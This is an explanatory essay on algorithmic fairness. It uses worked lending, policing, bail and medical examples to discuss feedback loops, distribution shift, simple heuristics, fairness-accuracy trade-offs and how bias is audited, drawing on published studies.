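The lender first predicts repayment rates of 70% and 30% for the two kinds of applicant but observes 74% and 26%. It retrains on those figures, sees about 75% and 25%, and soon reaches the stable model. The optimal model is badly calibrated, since it predicts 83% for people who repay 77% of the time. But its average error is lower than the stable model's, because its extreme predictions push the two repayment rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

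The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the lender's prediction error. Weak applicants would repay 30% of the time at the common interest rate, but only 23% of the time under the optimal model. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which means predicting existing patterns better, from steering, which means changing the patterns to make them easier to predict. A lender that looks only at its error rate cannot tell whether learning or steering has reduced it.

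A stable model is hard to fault from its own records. The lender predicts that 25% of weak applicants will repay, and 25% do, so an auditor would find the prediction perfectly calibrated. But the records do not show that more would have repaid at a lower interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. *Performative Prediction* defines stability without requiring that it benefit anyone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape their own data while their predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

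Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

εβ / γ < 1

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least this ratio. In the lending example the distance falls by four-fifths each time, from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never converge.

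The basic theory assumes that using the same model again always produces the same data. This describes the two districts poorly, because records accumulate there and the same patrol rule gives a different result each month. The theory also leaves out changes the system did not cause, such as a recession. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real starting data but had to model how people would respond.

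### Evidence from systems in use

Lum and Isaac, Ensign and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Perdomo and colleagues all assumed how people or records would react to a system. Their work shows that feedback can cause serious errors under plausible conditions. Measuring feedback in practice is harder because crime and credit also change for other reasons.

A feedback loop seems to have affected Google Flu Trends, a working system that estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and consistently predicted too many cases between 2011 and 2014. According to Lum and Isaac, many observers blame changes to Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related queries to people who did not have flu. The system then counted those searches as signs of illness. If the observers are right, the loop ran through the records, since the suggestions changed what people typed but not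 how many were ill.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, addresses its title question with a randomised controlled trial in the field. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's algorithm. Studying arrests covers only part of the feedback loop, because later forecasts can also change when the software retrains on the incidents that its patrols found. A police force could measure this effect by sending a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places and comparing what they find with the forecasts.

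## Conditions that change after training

A model can become unfair because of events unrelated to its decisions. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that warns hospitals of sepsis. In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, patients and their symptoms changed so much that alerts rose by 43%, and the software was temporarily disabled. This is an example of distribution shift, which researchers define as any difference between a model's training data and the cases it now processes.

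### One recession, three changes

Suppose a recession closes a large factory whose workers mostly live on the east side of town. The office staff who live on the west side keep their jobs. A lender that serves both sides could see three kinds of change.

One possible change is in who applies, which is often called covariate shift. Before the recession, 500 of every 1,000 east-side applicants scored 0.9 and the other 500 scored 0.5. Now more people with shaky finances need loans, so 200 score 0.9 and 800 score 0.5. The scores are still calibrated, and 90% of the people the lender accepts, those who score 0.9, still repay. But its acceptance rate on the east side falls from 50% to 20%, and the false negative rate rises from 36% to 69%, because a larger share of the applicants who would repay have low scores.

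The base rate can also change, which researchers call prior probability shift or label shift. For example, a smaller share of east-side applicants repay because some lose their wages. In the pure form of this shift, the proportions of repayers and defaulters change, but the application data within each group look the same as before.

Finally, the relationship between features and outcomes can change, which is known as concept drift. Twenty years in the same job used to predict repayment. After the factory closes, twenty years there may predict default, while twenty years in an office still predicts repayment. The model may no longer meet any fairness criterion it met before, because the same length of employment now predicts different outcomes for factory and office workers.

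### When only the base rate changes

Suppose half of the applicants on each side would repay. The model's true positive rate, the share of repayers it accepts, is 80%, and its false positive rate is 20%. The recession then cuts the east side's base rate to 20%. For every 1,000 applicants:

| | West side, and east side before | East side after |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Accepted and repay | 400 | 160 |
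| Accepted and default | 100 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| **Share accepted** | **50%** | **32%** |
| **Accepted applicants who repay** | **80%** | **50%** |
| Lender's profit | 0 | −480 units |

Equalised odds still holds, but demographic parity and predictive parity have both failed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this happens in general when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. For a group with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

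acceptance rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

PPV = p × TPR / acceptance rate

Equalised odds compares only TPR and FPR, which do not depend on the base rate p. The acceptance rate changes by TPR − FPR times the change in p, so here each 10-point fall in p lowers it by 6 points. A model that better separates repayers from defaulters therefore drifts further from demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan show that demographic parity can hold both before and after such a change only if the model is useless or the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly.

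Equalised odds holds only while the lender keeps making decisions the same way, which in this example costs the lender 1.5 units per east-side loan. If its old scores were calibrated, the lender can correct them with Bayes' rule. The odds of repayment on the east side have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so each east-side applicant's odds fall to a quarter of what they were. Someone who scored 0.80 now has an even chance of repaying, and an applicant needs an old score of about 0.94 to have a true chance of 0.80. If the lender applies its existing threshold of 0.8 to the corrected scores, it will refuse more of the east-side applicants who would repay, and equalised odds will fail too.

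The lender does not have to wait two years for defaults before making this correction. If TPR and FPR are unchanged, it can work out the new base rate from the share of people its old rule accepts:

p = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.20

Asiaee and Aryan built a method on this principle. It estimates each group's new base rate without new outcomes, corrects the scores and then sets separate thresholds that equalise acceptance rates. They tested it on US census data about incomes, resampled so that the base rates became 15% and 40%. Without adjustment, the gap in acceptance rates was 18.9 percentage points and accuracy was 84.6%. The method cut the gap to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy to 82.1%. On artificial data, it cut the gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but the violation of equalised odds grew from about 3 points to 15. Adjusting the thresholds without correcting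 the scores did almost as well on acceptance rates, with a gap of 2.3 points.

In these experiments, the researchers changed only the base rates. The results confirm the formulas but do not show how often real changes take this form. The lender would also see an acceptance rate of 32% if half of the east side still repaid but the model now recognised only 44% of those who did. A lender relying on the formula would then wrongly conclude that repayment had collapsed, and would turn away good borrowers.

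### Tests in new places and later years

In practice, several conditions tend to change at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from two US states (*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*). Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

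To find out why, the researchers tested each part of the data separately. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common and others less so. Even for patients with the same condition, the photographs differed. Each fairness measure carries over to new data only if some part of the data stays the same. Equalised odds, for example, carries over if people with the same outcome in the same group have the same range of features in both datasets. The Colombian data met none of these requirements.

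The same researchers also tried correcting a model before using it elsewhere. The model predicted which patients would spend more than three days in intensive care, and they adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in a medical centre's general units. The adjustment reduced the violation almost to zero in those units. It raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 in the centre's cardiac units, which a developer who tested only in the general units would have missed.

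Moving a model between US states also gives unpredictable results. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and co-authors used census surveys to predict who earned more than $50,000. They trained a model in one state, adjusted it to satisfy demographic parity between races there, and tested it in the others, where it often violated parity. The adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Adjusting state by state achieved about the same parity nationally as a single national adjustment, with accuracy of 80.2% instead of 79.2%.

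Using a model in a later year made less difference than using it in a different place. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap between races hardly changed, with or without an adjustment. The US economy grew steadily in those years, however, so this is weak evidence of what would happen in a recession. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that racial gaps in a credit model changed most in 2020 and 2021, but it simulated the recession, and the gap in acceptance rates stayed between about 1 and 3 percentage points.

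Davis and colleagues trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter until 2023. The full data cover more than 1.7 million operations. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, the gap in calibration narrowed, but only because the predictions became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women. Someone who monitored only that gap would have seen an apparent improvement in fairness, although the predictions had not improved for either group.

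### Auditing for the worst case

An auditor who doesn't know what will change can ask how unfair a model could become if its population changed slightly. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) developed a way to calculate this. They find the largest fairness gap that any population within a chosen distance of the auditor's sample would produce. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other.

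In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most a small amount. The worst case then depends on how many people are close to the threshold. Suppose a lender accepts 70% of the people who would repay in one group and 65% in another. If 4% of the first group's repayers are just below the threshold and 6% of the second group's are just above it, a small change could raise the first rate to 74% and lower the second to 59%, widening the measured gap of 5 points to 15. The auditor also has to check the opposite movement, in case it produces a larger gap.

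A single measurement can mislead even when the population hasn't changed. Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. The measured fairness gaps varied widely even when the model stayed the same, especially in the data on home-equity credit applications. The researchers then trained 10,000 models on samples of the credit data and compared each model's worst-case gap with its gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it must be to serve as a guarantee.

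Guarantees are harder to give for small groups. One sufficient test adds the measured gap to

share of all applicants near the threshold / share of applicants in the smaller group

If 2% of applicants are near the threshold, this adds 4 points when the groups are equal in size and 20 points when one group makes up a tenth of applicants. A model may therefore fail the test because a group is small, even if it treats that group well.

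The method holds each group's size and base rate fixed, so it would not have shown the lender the risk to demographic parity before the factory closed. This matters less for equalised odds. Base rates do not affect it, so a guarantee against small changes in features should still hold if base rates change at the same time. The auditor must also choose the distance, and the method provides no estimate of how far a recession would move people. Ehyaei and colleagues used a mathematical setting of 0.01 in their test on credit data, rather than a distance forecast from economic conditions.

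*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training models so that their fairness holds for any mix of groups, without the developer needing to know in advance who will apply. Another approach is to monitor models after launch, because, as *KAISEN* (2026) notes, fairness can deteriorate while overall performance looks stable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a monitor tracked 21 models that had been corrected for unfairness. It raised an alarm during simulated shifts if a model's fairness gap stayed far enough above 0.1 for long enough. It flagged nine models almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five more during the shift and never flagged the other seven, which included the consumer loan models. The researchers had scaled each shift to the size of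 the original correction, so this doesn't show that lending is safer than other fields.

### Simple rules in an unstable world

In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess. He calls this the stable-world principle. Predicting whether someone will reoffend does not meet these conditions, and he argues that simple rules often do as well or better there.

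In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and argue that statistics is the right tool only for risk. Under uncertainty, ignoring information can make a prediction more accurate, partly because of the trade-off between bias and variance. Conditions can also change after the data were collected. In Gigerenzer's example, a river has a better safety record than the local trees, but a sensible parent ignores that record after a neighbour reports that a crocodile ate her child at the river the day before.

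His main evidence is a comparison with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms and kept 45. The system had learned that flu comes in winter, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, it predicted too few cases for months. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. The new version then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

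Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared Google's system with a rule that uses a single number, the share of doctor visits due to flu in the most recent week, as its prediction for this week. If the share rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the rule is off by about 9% of the true figure. Its average error between March 2007 and August 2015 was also about 9%, while Google's was 20%. The rule was more accurate in every year and against every version of Google's system.

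### How far the flu result generalises

The two methods differed in their data as well as their complexity. The simple rule used official counts of doctor visits, while Google's system relied on searches, which people also make when flu is in the news. *Social media*, a review of methods for tracking outbreaks, gives these news-driven searches as one reason for the overestimates. A complex model using the official counts might have done much better.

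In later studies, which Gigerenzer also describes, both sides used the same kind of data. In one, a neural network and three other models could not beat the simple rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network was best at three or four weeks. Another covered February 2021 to May 2022, and the most accurate of its 14 models was exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives more weight to recent figures. None of the others consistently beat the one-number rule. These results support Gigerenzer for short forecasts in disrupted conditions, but the models date from 2022 or earlier.

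Flu may also be an unusually favourable case for simple rules. *Decoding human behavior with big data*, by Katsikopoulos and Canellas, reports that across 64 classification tasks, two kinds of simple rule were wrong 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 20.4% for CART, a standard method for building decision trees. CART tended to do better on easy tasks and the simple rules on hard ones. This is good evidence that simple rules can be competitive. But CART dates from 1984 and is itself designed to be easy to understand, so the comparison doesn't test simple rules against the most powerful alternatives.

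A complex model can also adapt, by retraining often or giving recent data more weight. For example, researchers have combined Google searches with the latest official figures. But retraining does not reliably restore fairness. Davis and colleagues updated their hospital models whenever overall calibration slipped. The gap in accuracy between women and men then returned almost to its original size for readmission but did not change for pneumonia. The pneumonia updates improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, which undid the narrowing of that gap.

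Lenders would find it hard to copy the flu rule. Flu counts arrive weekly, but a default can take two years to appear, so a lender's most recent loans with complete outcomes were made before the recession. Discarding old records would also hurt small groups most. A lender with 250 past borrowers from some group over ten years might have only 25 from the last year, too few to show whether the group's members are worth lending to.

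Nor does simplicity make a rule fair. Gigerenzer describes a bail rule, developed from 165,000 US court cases, that predicts whether defendants will miss their court date. It matched complex models that used 64 features, and it needs only two:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| Over 50 | 0 | | |

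The rule recommends release for anyone with fewer than 3.5 points. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date scores 4 and has to post bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record scores 3 and is released. Nobody over 50 can score more than 3, however many dates they have missed. Age may well predict missed dates, but whether a court should count it against a defendant is a separate question.

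A simple rule can also reproduce other people's prejudices. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe a study of bail hearings in two London courts, which found that three facts predicted magistrates' decisions better than a weighted sum of 25 facts. Magistrates refused unconditional bail if the prosecution had opposed it, or if the police or an earlier court had imposed conditions. If the police impose conditions more readily on one ethnic group, magistrates who decide this way will pass the disparity on. Because the rule is simple, this problem is easy to see, and a court could respond by examining how the police set their conditions.

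## Efficiency against fairness, now and over time

Whether making decisions fairer makes them less efficient, as many people assume, depends partly on what efficiency means. It may mean accuracy, the institution's profit, or the total welfare of everyone the decisions affect.

An applicant has a 70% chance of repaying a loan that would lose the lender half a unit on average. A lender that wants to be right as often as possible accepts her because she will probably repay, but a lender that wants profit refuses her. Total welfare also includes what she gains from the loan and what she suffers if she defaults. If her expected net benefit is worth more than half a unit, refusing her is inefficient for society.

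### The cost in a single round

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out how much fairness requirements reduce the total benefit of an institution's decisions when it estimates risk correctly and counts only immediate effects. In their example, a court decides whom to detain before trial. As with the lender's break-even threshold, the court does best with a single threshold for everyone, set where the risk of a violent crime equals the cost of detention, measured in crimes prevented. The best way to meet a requirement such as demographic parity is usually to set a different threshold for each group, which reduces the total benefit.

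With a threshold of 0.8, the lender with equally large groups A and B earns a total profit of 500 units. The most profitable way to reach demographic parity is to accept 30% of each group, which earns 275 units, so the requirement costs the lender 45% of its profit.

To estimate the cost in bail decisions, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. They built their own model of violent reoffending and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants under every rule. They then compared the best rule under each requirement with a single threshold:

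| Requirement | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

With equal detention rates, a court that detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants would hold 51 low-risk people, meaning people it would have released under the single threshold, and release 51 riskier ones in their place. But the single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

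*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports that making models fairer hardly reduced their accuracy in four settings where help was scarce. One model selected 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental-health outreach intended to keep them out of jail. Another selected 10,000 students in El Salvador who were likely to leave school. A third ranked buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, and the fourth ranked school fundraising appeals that might need help.

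The researchers measured accuracy by the share of selected cases that turned out to need help. They measured fairness by equality of opportunity, which means that the programme reaches the same share of needy cases in each group. At first this share differed widely between groups. In Kansas, for example, it was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise these shares without changing the number selected, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point in every setting.

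Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps explain this result. When a programme can help only the people with the highest scores, those just below the cut-off may need help almost as often as those just above it. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who each have a 52% chance of needing help with 50 who each have a 50% chance. It would expect to reach one fewer person in need, which lowers its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The lender loses much more, because to accept 30% of each group it must give up 300 profitable loans in group A and make 100 loss-making ones in group B.

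The bail and public-policy results also differ less than they seem, because they use different scales. Suppose that out of every 1,000 defendants, 700 are released and 80 of those would commit a violent crime. A 9% increase would then mean about 7 more offenders, equivalent to a fall of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy among the 300 detained. That is still a larger loss than in any of the four policy settings, and it would mean about 7 more victims of violent crime.

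Rodolfa and colleagues expect the trade-off to be larger where a programme has places for many people, or where its data predict need much less accurately for one group.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

A fairness requirement can make decisions more accurate if the training labels are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a model trained on records that list some of a disadvantaged group's successes as failures.

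In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, half with strong files and half with weak ones. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong files would repay, as would 20% of those with weak files. A lender that wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept applicants with strong files from both groups. But this lender's records wrongly list half of the second group's repayers as defaulters.

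| Rule | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong files from the first group only | 450 | 700 |
| Accept strong files from both groups | 550 | 400 |
| Refuse everyone | 750 | 1,000 |

A lender that trusts its records chooses the first rule. Equality of opportunity forbids this, because the rule accepts 80% of the first group's recorded repayers and none of the second's. The lender may accept strong files from both groups, because the recording errors affected strong and weak files equally, so 80% of the recorded repayers in each group still have strong files. Accepting strong files from both groups produces the fewest recorded mistakes of any rule that satisfies the requirement, so the lender chooses it and makes 300 fewer true mistakes.

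The choice of requirement matters because equalised odds would forbid the best rule. The mislabelled repayers make that rule's false positive rate look like 40% in the second group and 20% in the first. Blum and Stangl also show that demographic parity can fail if the disadvantaged group's repayers are missing from the records.

Their proof assumes that the groups have equal base rates and are equally predictable, and that the errors in the labels are unrelated to applicants' features. The advantaged group must also be large enough to keep the model from refusing everyone. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the method works even when most of that group's repayers are mislabelled. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any distribution of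 data, if the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust. If the groups' repayment rates really differ, the same requirement may force a lender to accept bad risks.

These findings are compatible with the single-threshold result. A fairness requirement only removes options, so it can never improve an institution's best score on the measure the institution is optimising. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that this measure is correct, so losing the best option makes decisions worse, though possibly only slightly if the remaining options are nearly as good. In Blum and Stangl's model, the measure is wrong, and the requirement removes rules that only appear to be better.

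### More accurate predictions, wider gaps

Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend better data to reduce errors without using different thresholds. But more accurate predictions do not help every group equally. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional models of mortgage default with machine learning models on US data, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new models.

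A simplified version of an example from Fuster and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose 6% of people with medium-sized loans default, compared with 14% of people with very small or very large ones. If half of all loans are medium-sized, a model that can fit only a straight line estimates a 10% risk for everyone. A more flexible model fits the curve. If three-quarters of one group and a quarter of another, equally large group have medium-sized loans, the groups' average estimated risks become 8% and 12%. Nobody's behaviour has changed, and the new estimates are more accurate. A flexible model can also use combinations of other features to infer characteristics the lender has excluded, such as race.

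Fuster and colleagues then simulated how lenders would use the predictions. They report in a VoxEU column that machine learning widened gaps in the interest rates offered to borrowers but helped disadvantaged groups in approval decisions. Lenders using the technology could therefore approve more Black and Hispanic applicants for mortgages while charging Black and Hispanic borrowers more on average.

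### A loan that pays for itself later

Profit also depends on the period over which a lender measures it. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom that assigned applicants to loan examiners roughly at random. The researchers used differences between the examiners to estimate the profit on loans at the margin of approval. They found bias against immigrant and older applicants when they used long-run profit, but not with the short-run measure by which the lender judged its examiners. An examiner could therefore do well on the short-run measure while reducing the lender's long-run profit.

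In lending models, a loan can also affect the borrower's later ability to repay. Suppose an applicant has a 0.75 chance of repaying, and lending to her loses 0.25 units on average. If the loan raises her chance to 0.85, perhaps because it pays for training, her next loan earns 0.25 units on average and makes up the loss. A third loan on the same terms would put the lender in profit. If the lender had refused her and her chance had stayed at 0.75, it would have earned nothing from her.

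The result changes if the effect of the loan depends on whether she repays it. The table assumes that the lender offers a second loan only to people whose chance has reached 0.80:

| Effect of the first loan | Chance after repaying | Chance after defaulting | Average chance | Lender's average profit over two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Harms defaulters only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.25 |
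| Helps repayers and harms defaulters | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.735 | +0.05 |

If the loan only harms defaulters, the lender never recovers its cost and the applicants end up worse off on average. In the last case, the lender makes a profit even though the average applicant has become less able to repay. It offers a second loan to the three-quarters who repaid, earning 0.40 units on each, and refuses the rest, so it loses no money from their reduced ability to repay.

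### The price of fairness over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, analysed how this kind of investment affects the trade-off. They define the price of fairness as the share of profit that a fairness requirement can cost in the worst case:

price of fairness = the largest possible value of 1 − (best profit under the requirement / best profit without it)

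Their requirement limits the gap between two groups' average scores after people have repaid or defaulted. They proved that this requirement can cost the lender almost all of its profit in a single round, even if the groups are nearly identical.

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people, and 900 in each group have a 50% chance of repaying. The other 100 have a 95% chance in the first group and a 75% chance in the second. As in the delayed-impact model, repayment adds 75 points to a person's credit score and default subtracts 150. Lending to the 100 best applicants in the first group earns the lender 75 units and raises each borrower's score by about 64 points on average.

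Suppose the lender may not widen the gap between the groups' average scores. To offset one such loan, it would have to make 3.4 loans to applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, whose scores rise by about 19 points each. Those loans would lose 0.85 units to keep a profit of 0.75. The lender does better by lending to nobody, so the requirement costs it all of its profit even though 90% of each group is the same. In Jabbari and Wang's proof for similar groups, too, the requirement causes a large loss only if the permitted gap in scores is small compared with the share of people who differ.

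Over many rounds, fairness can cost the lender very little. Jabbari and Wang call people "investment candidates" if lending to them loses money now but is expected to raise their scores. In the running example, these applicants have between a two-thirds and a 0.8 chance of repaying. The lender keeps selecting them, along with applicants who are already profitable. The candidates' scores tend to rise towards the maximum, at which point they are as profitable as any borrower. If a borrower costs the lender 0.25 units in the first round, breaks even in the second and earns it 0.5 in each later round, the initial loss is about 6% of the later profit after ten rounds and 0.5% after a hundred. The gap between groups also narrows, partly because people in the advantaged group cannot rise above the maximum score.

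The proofs rely on strong assumptions. In one version, everyone the lender selects must already be very unlikely to default, and each repayment must cut the chance of default by at least two-thirds. An applicant with a 25% chance of default would not qualify. In the other version, each person gets many loans before the lender adjusts their score, so one unlucky default has little effect. The permitted gap must also be wide enough to allow for people whom the lender never selects, because their scores do not improve.

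Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, without the assumption about how quickly success reduces failure. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised profit in each round. It also earned more than two policies that limited the gap in every round. This suggests the result does not depend entirely on the proofs' assumptions, although the researchers still specified how scores responded.

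### When a fairer policy benefits both sides

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a lender would have done better to choose a fairer policy. They start with policies that offer the best available trade-offs between the lender's loss and fairness on existing data, then compare each policy's results on the population it creates. A fairer policy "dominates" another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

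Whether greater fairness benefits the lender depends on how the lender pursues it. The lender may try to improve the position of the worse-off group without accepting fewer people from any group, an approach the researchers call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. Under this approach, some increase in fairness benefits the lender if a disadvantaged applicant at its break-even point would, on average, cost it less after being accepted than after being refused.

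Suppose such an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, so her first loan earns nothing on average. If she repays and her chance rises to 85%, her next loan earns 0.25 units on average. If she defaults, the lender refuses her and loses nothing more. Accepting her raises the lender's expected profit in the next round by 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2 units. Under these costs, any increase in her ability to repay after the first loan is repaid makes accepting her worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies to people slightly below the threshold.

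The comparison covers only the results after people's scores have changed, so it leaves out the lender's losses in the first round. These losses are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point but grow as the threshold falls. A policy that dominates in this comparison could still lose money over the two rounds combined.

The researchers call a lender egalitarian if it tries to close the gap between groups, which it may do partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group. To benefit, it must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, without helping the disadvantaged group so much that a gap opens in the other direction.

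Valdrighi and colleagues tested both approaches on US credit scores, assuming that a default cost five times what a repaid loan earned. The population was 88% white and 12% Black. A small shift towards Rawlsian fairness lowered the threshold for Black applicants, hardly changed the one for white applicants and improved the lender's later results. The egalitarian version raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700 at one setting. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender's later results under this version were best when it gave fairness no weight.

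The benefit also depended on how much repayment raised borrowers' scores. When repayment added 37.5 points, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620 under the smallest shift towards Rawlsian fairness that no fairer policy dominated. When it added 150 points, the threshold fell to about 550.

In the delayed-impact model, applicants benefit from a loan only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A lender that breaks even at 80% can therefore lower its threshold somewhat without harming new borrowers. If it goes below two-thirds, it may still look fairer by its own measure even as its new borrowers' scores fall.

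A lender's results can improve because applicants have become less able to repay. Suppose a lender judges itself by accuracy and counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a mistake. If it refuses an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, it is wrong half the time. If it first lends to her and a default lowers her chance of repaying to 20%, refusing her next time is wrong only a fifth of the time.

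Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raised scores and default lowered them by 150 points. Accepting more Black applicants reduced their average ability to repay but made the lender more accurate in the next round. The improvement disappeared when the researchers measured profit instead of accuracy, with refusals costing nothing. Some fairness measures can mislead in a similar way. Equality of opportunity, for example, counts refused people only if they would repay, so a policy can look fairer if it harms people until they would no longer repay.

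### If the lender cannot predict or cannot wait

Both long-run models assume that the lender meets the same people again, that it can set a separate threshold for each group, and that a given score always implies the same chance of repaying. But the law may forbid separate thresholds, and a recession could change the chance of repaying at a given score. A real lender also has limited capital and may lose a successful borrower to a competitor.

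Suppose only half of the borrowers who start at 0.75 return for a second loan. To recover its initial loss of 0.25 units, the lender then needs the returning borrowers' chance of repaying to reach 0.90 instead of 0.85. If the others borrow elsewhere, competing lenders benefit from its investment. A lender that may run out of money before the second round faces the one-round trade-off, regardless of the long-run results. In that case, a government or charity could cover the first loss if it considers the later benefit to borrowers worth paying for.

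Not knowing how people will respond is a different problem, which patience alone does not solve. The lender can learn from exploratory loans, but these cost money and may take years to produce results. Simonetto and Notarnicola (2022), in *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability*, propose a method for public subsidies that relies less on an accurate forecast. A funding agency starts with a rough estimate of how money affects each community in the long run, then adjusts its payments as it observes the results.

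In simulations of health and education subsidies in sub-Saharan Africa, the method could make outcomes more equal, but they easily became less equal when the agency also tried to give communities similar amounts of money. This compromise brought the communities no significant advantage. The simulations assume that outcomes depend on funding in a simple, stable way. An agency can correct its course only if it measures outcomes regularly.

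Even with a perfect forecast, an institution would still have to decide how much accuracy or profit to give up for fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to choose between imaginary systems for hiring, mortgages, prison sentences and medical insurance. In the hiring case, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Participants' preferences depended heavily on the setting. They also regarded unfair results as inaccurate, so they did not always see fairness and accuracy as separate aims.

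## How bias is detected

An auditor can test a system for bias by comparing decisions or error rates across groups, comparing the later outcomes of people accepted from each group, or submitting pairs of applications that differ in one trait. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Three tests and their blind spots

The simplest way to detect bias is to compare rates between groups. An auditor who knows each applicant's group and decision can compare acceptance rates, and one who also knows the outcomes can compare error rates. Neither comparison reveals the cause of a gap. In the running example, the lender held groups A and B to the same threshold, yet their error rates differed widely. Error rates are also affected by any faults in the outcome data, which are missing for refused applicants and may measure the wrong thing, as arrests do when used to measure crime.

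The outcome test, which economists credit to Gary Becker, needs outcomes only for the people whom the lender accepted. If a lender requires a higher chance of repayment from women than from men, the women who only just qualify should repay more often than the men who only just qualify. Comparing all accepted women with all accepted men can give the opposite answer. Suppose a lender accepts men whose chance of repaying is at least 0.80 but requires at least 0.85 from women. It lends to 500 men at 0.95 and 100 at 0.82, and to 100 women at 0.95 and 100 at 0.87. About 93% of the men and 91% of the women repay, which makes the lender look lenient towards women, even though it refuses women at 0.82 who would earn it 0.1 units each. The double standard is visible only among the riskiest borrowers it accepts, where 87% of the women and 82% of the men repay.

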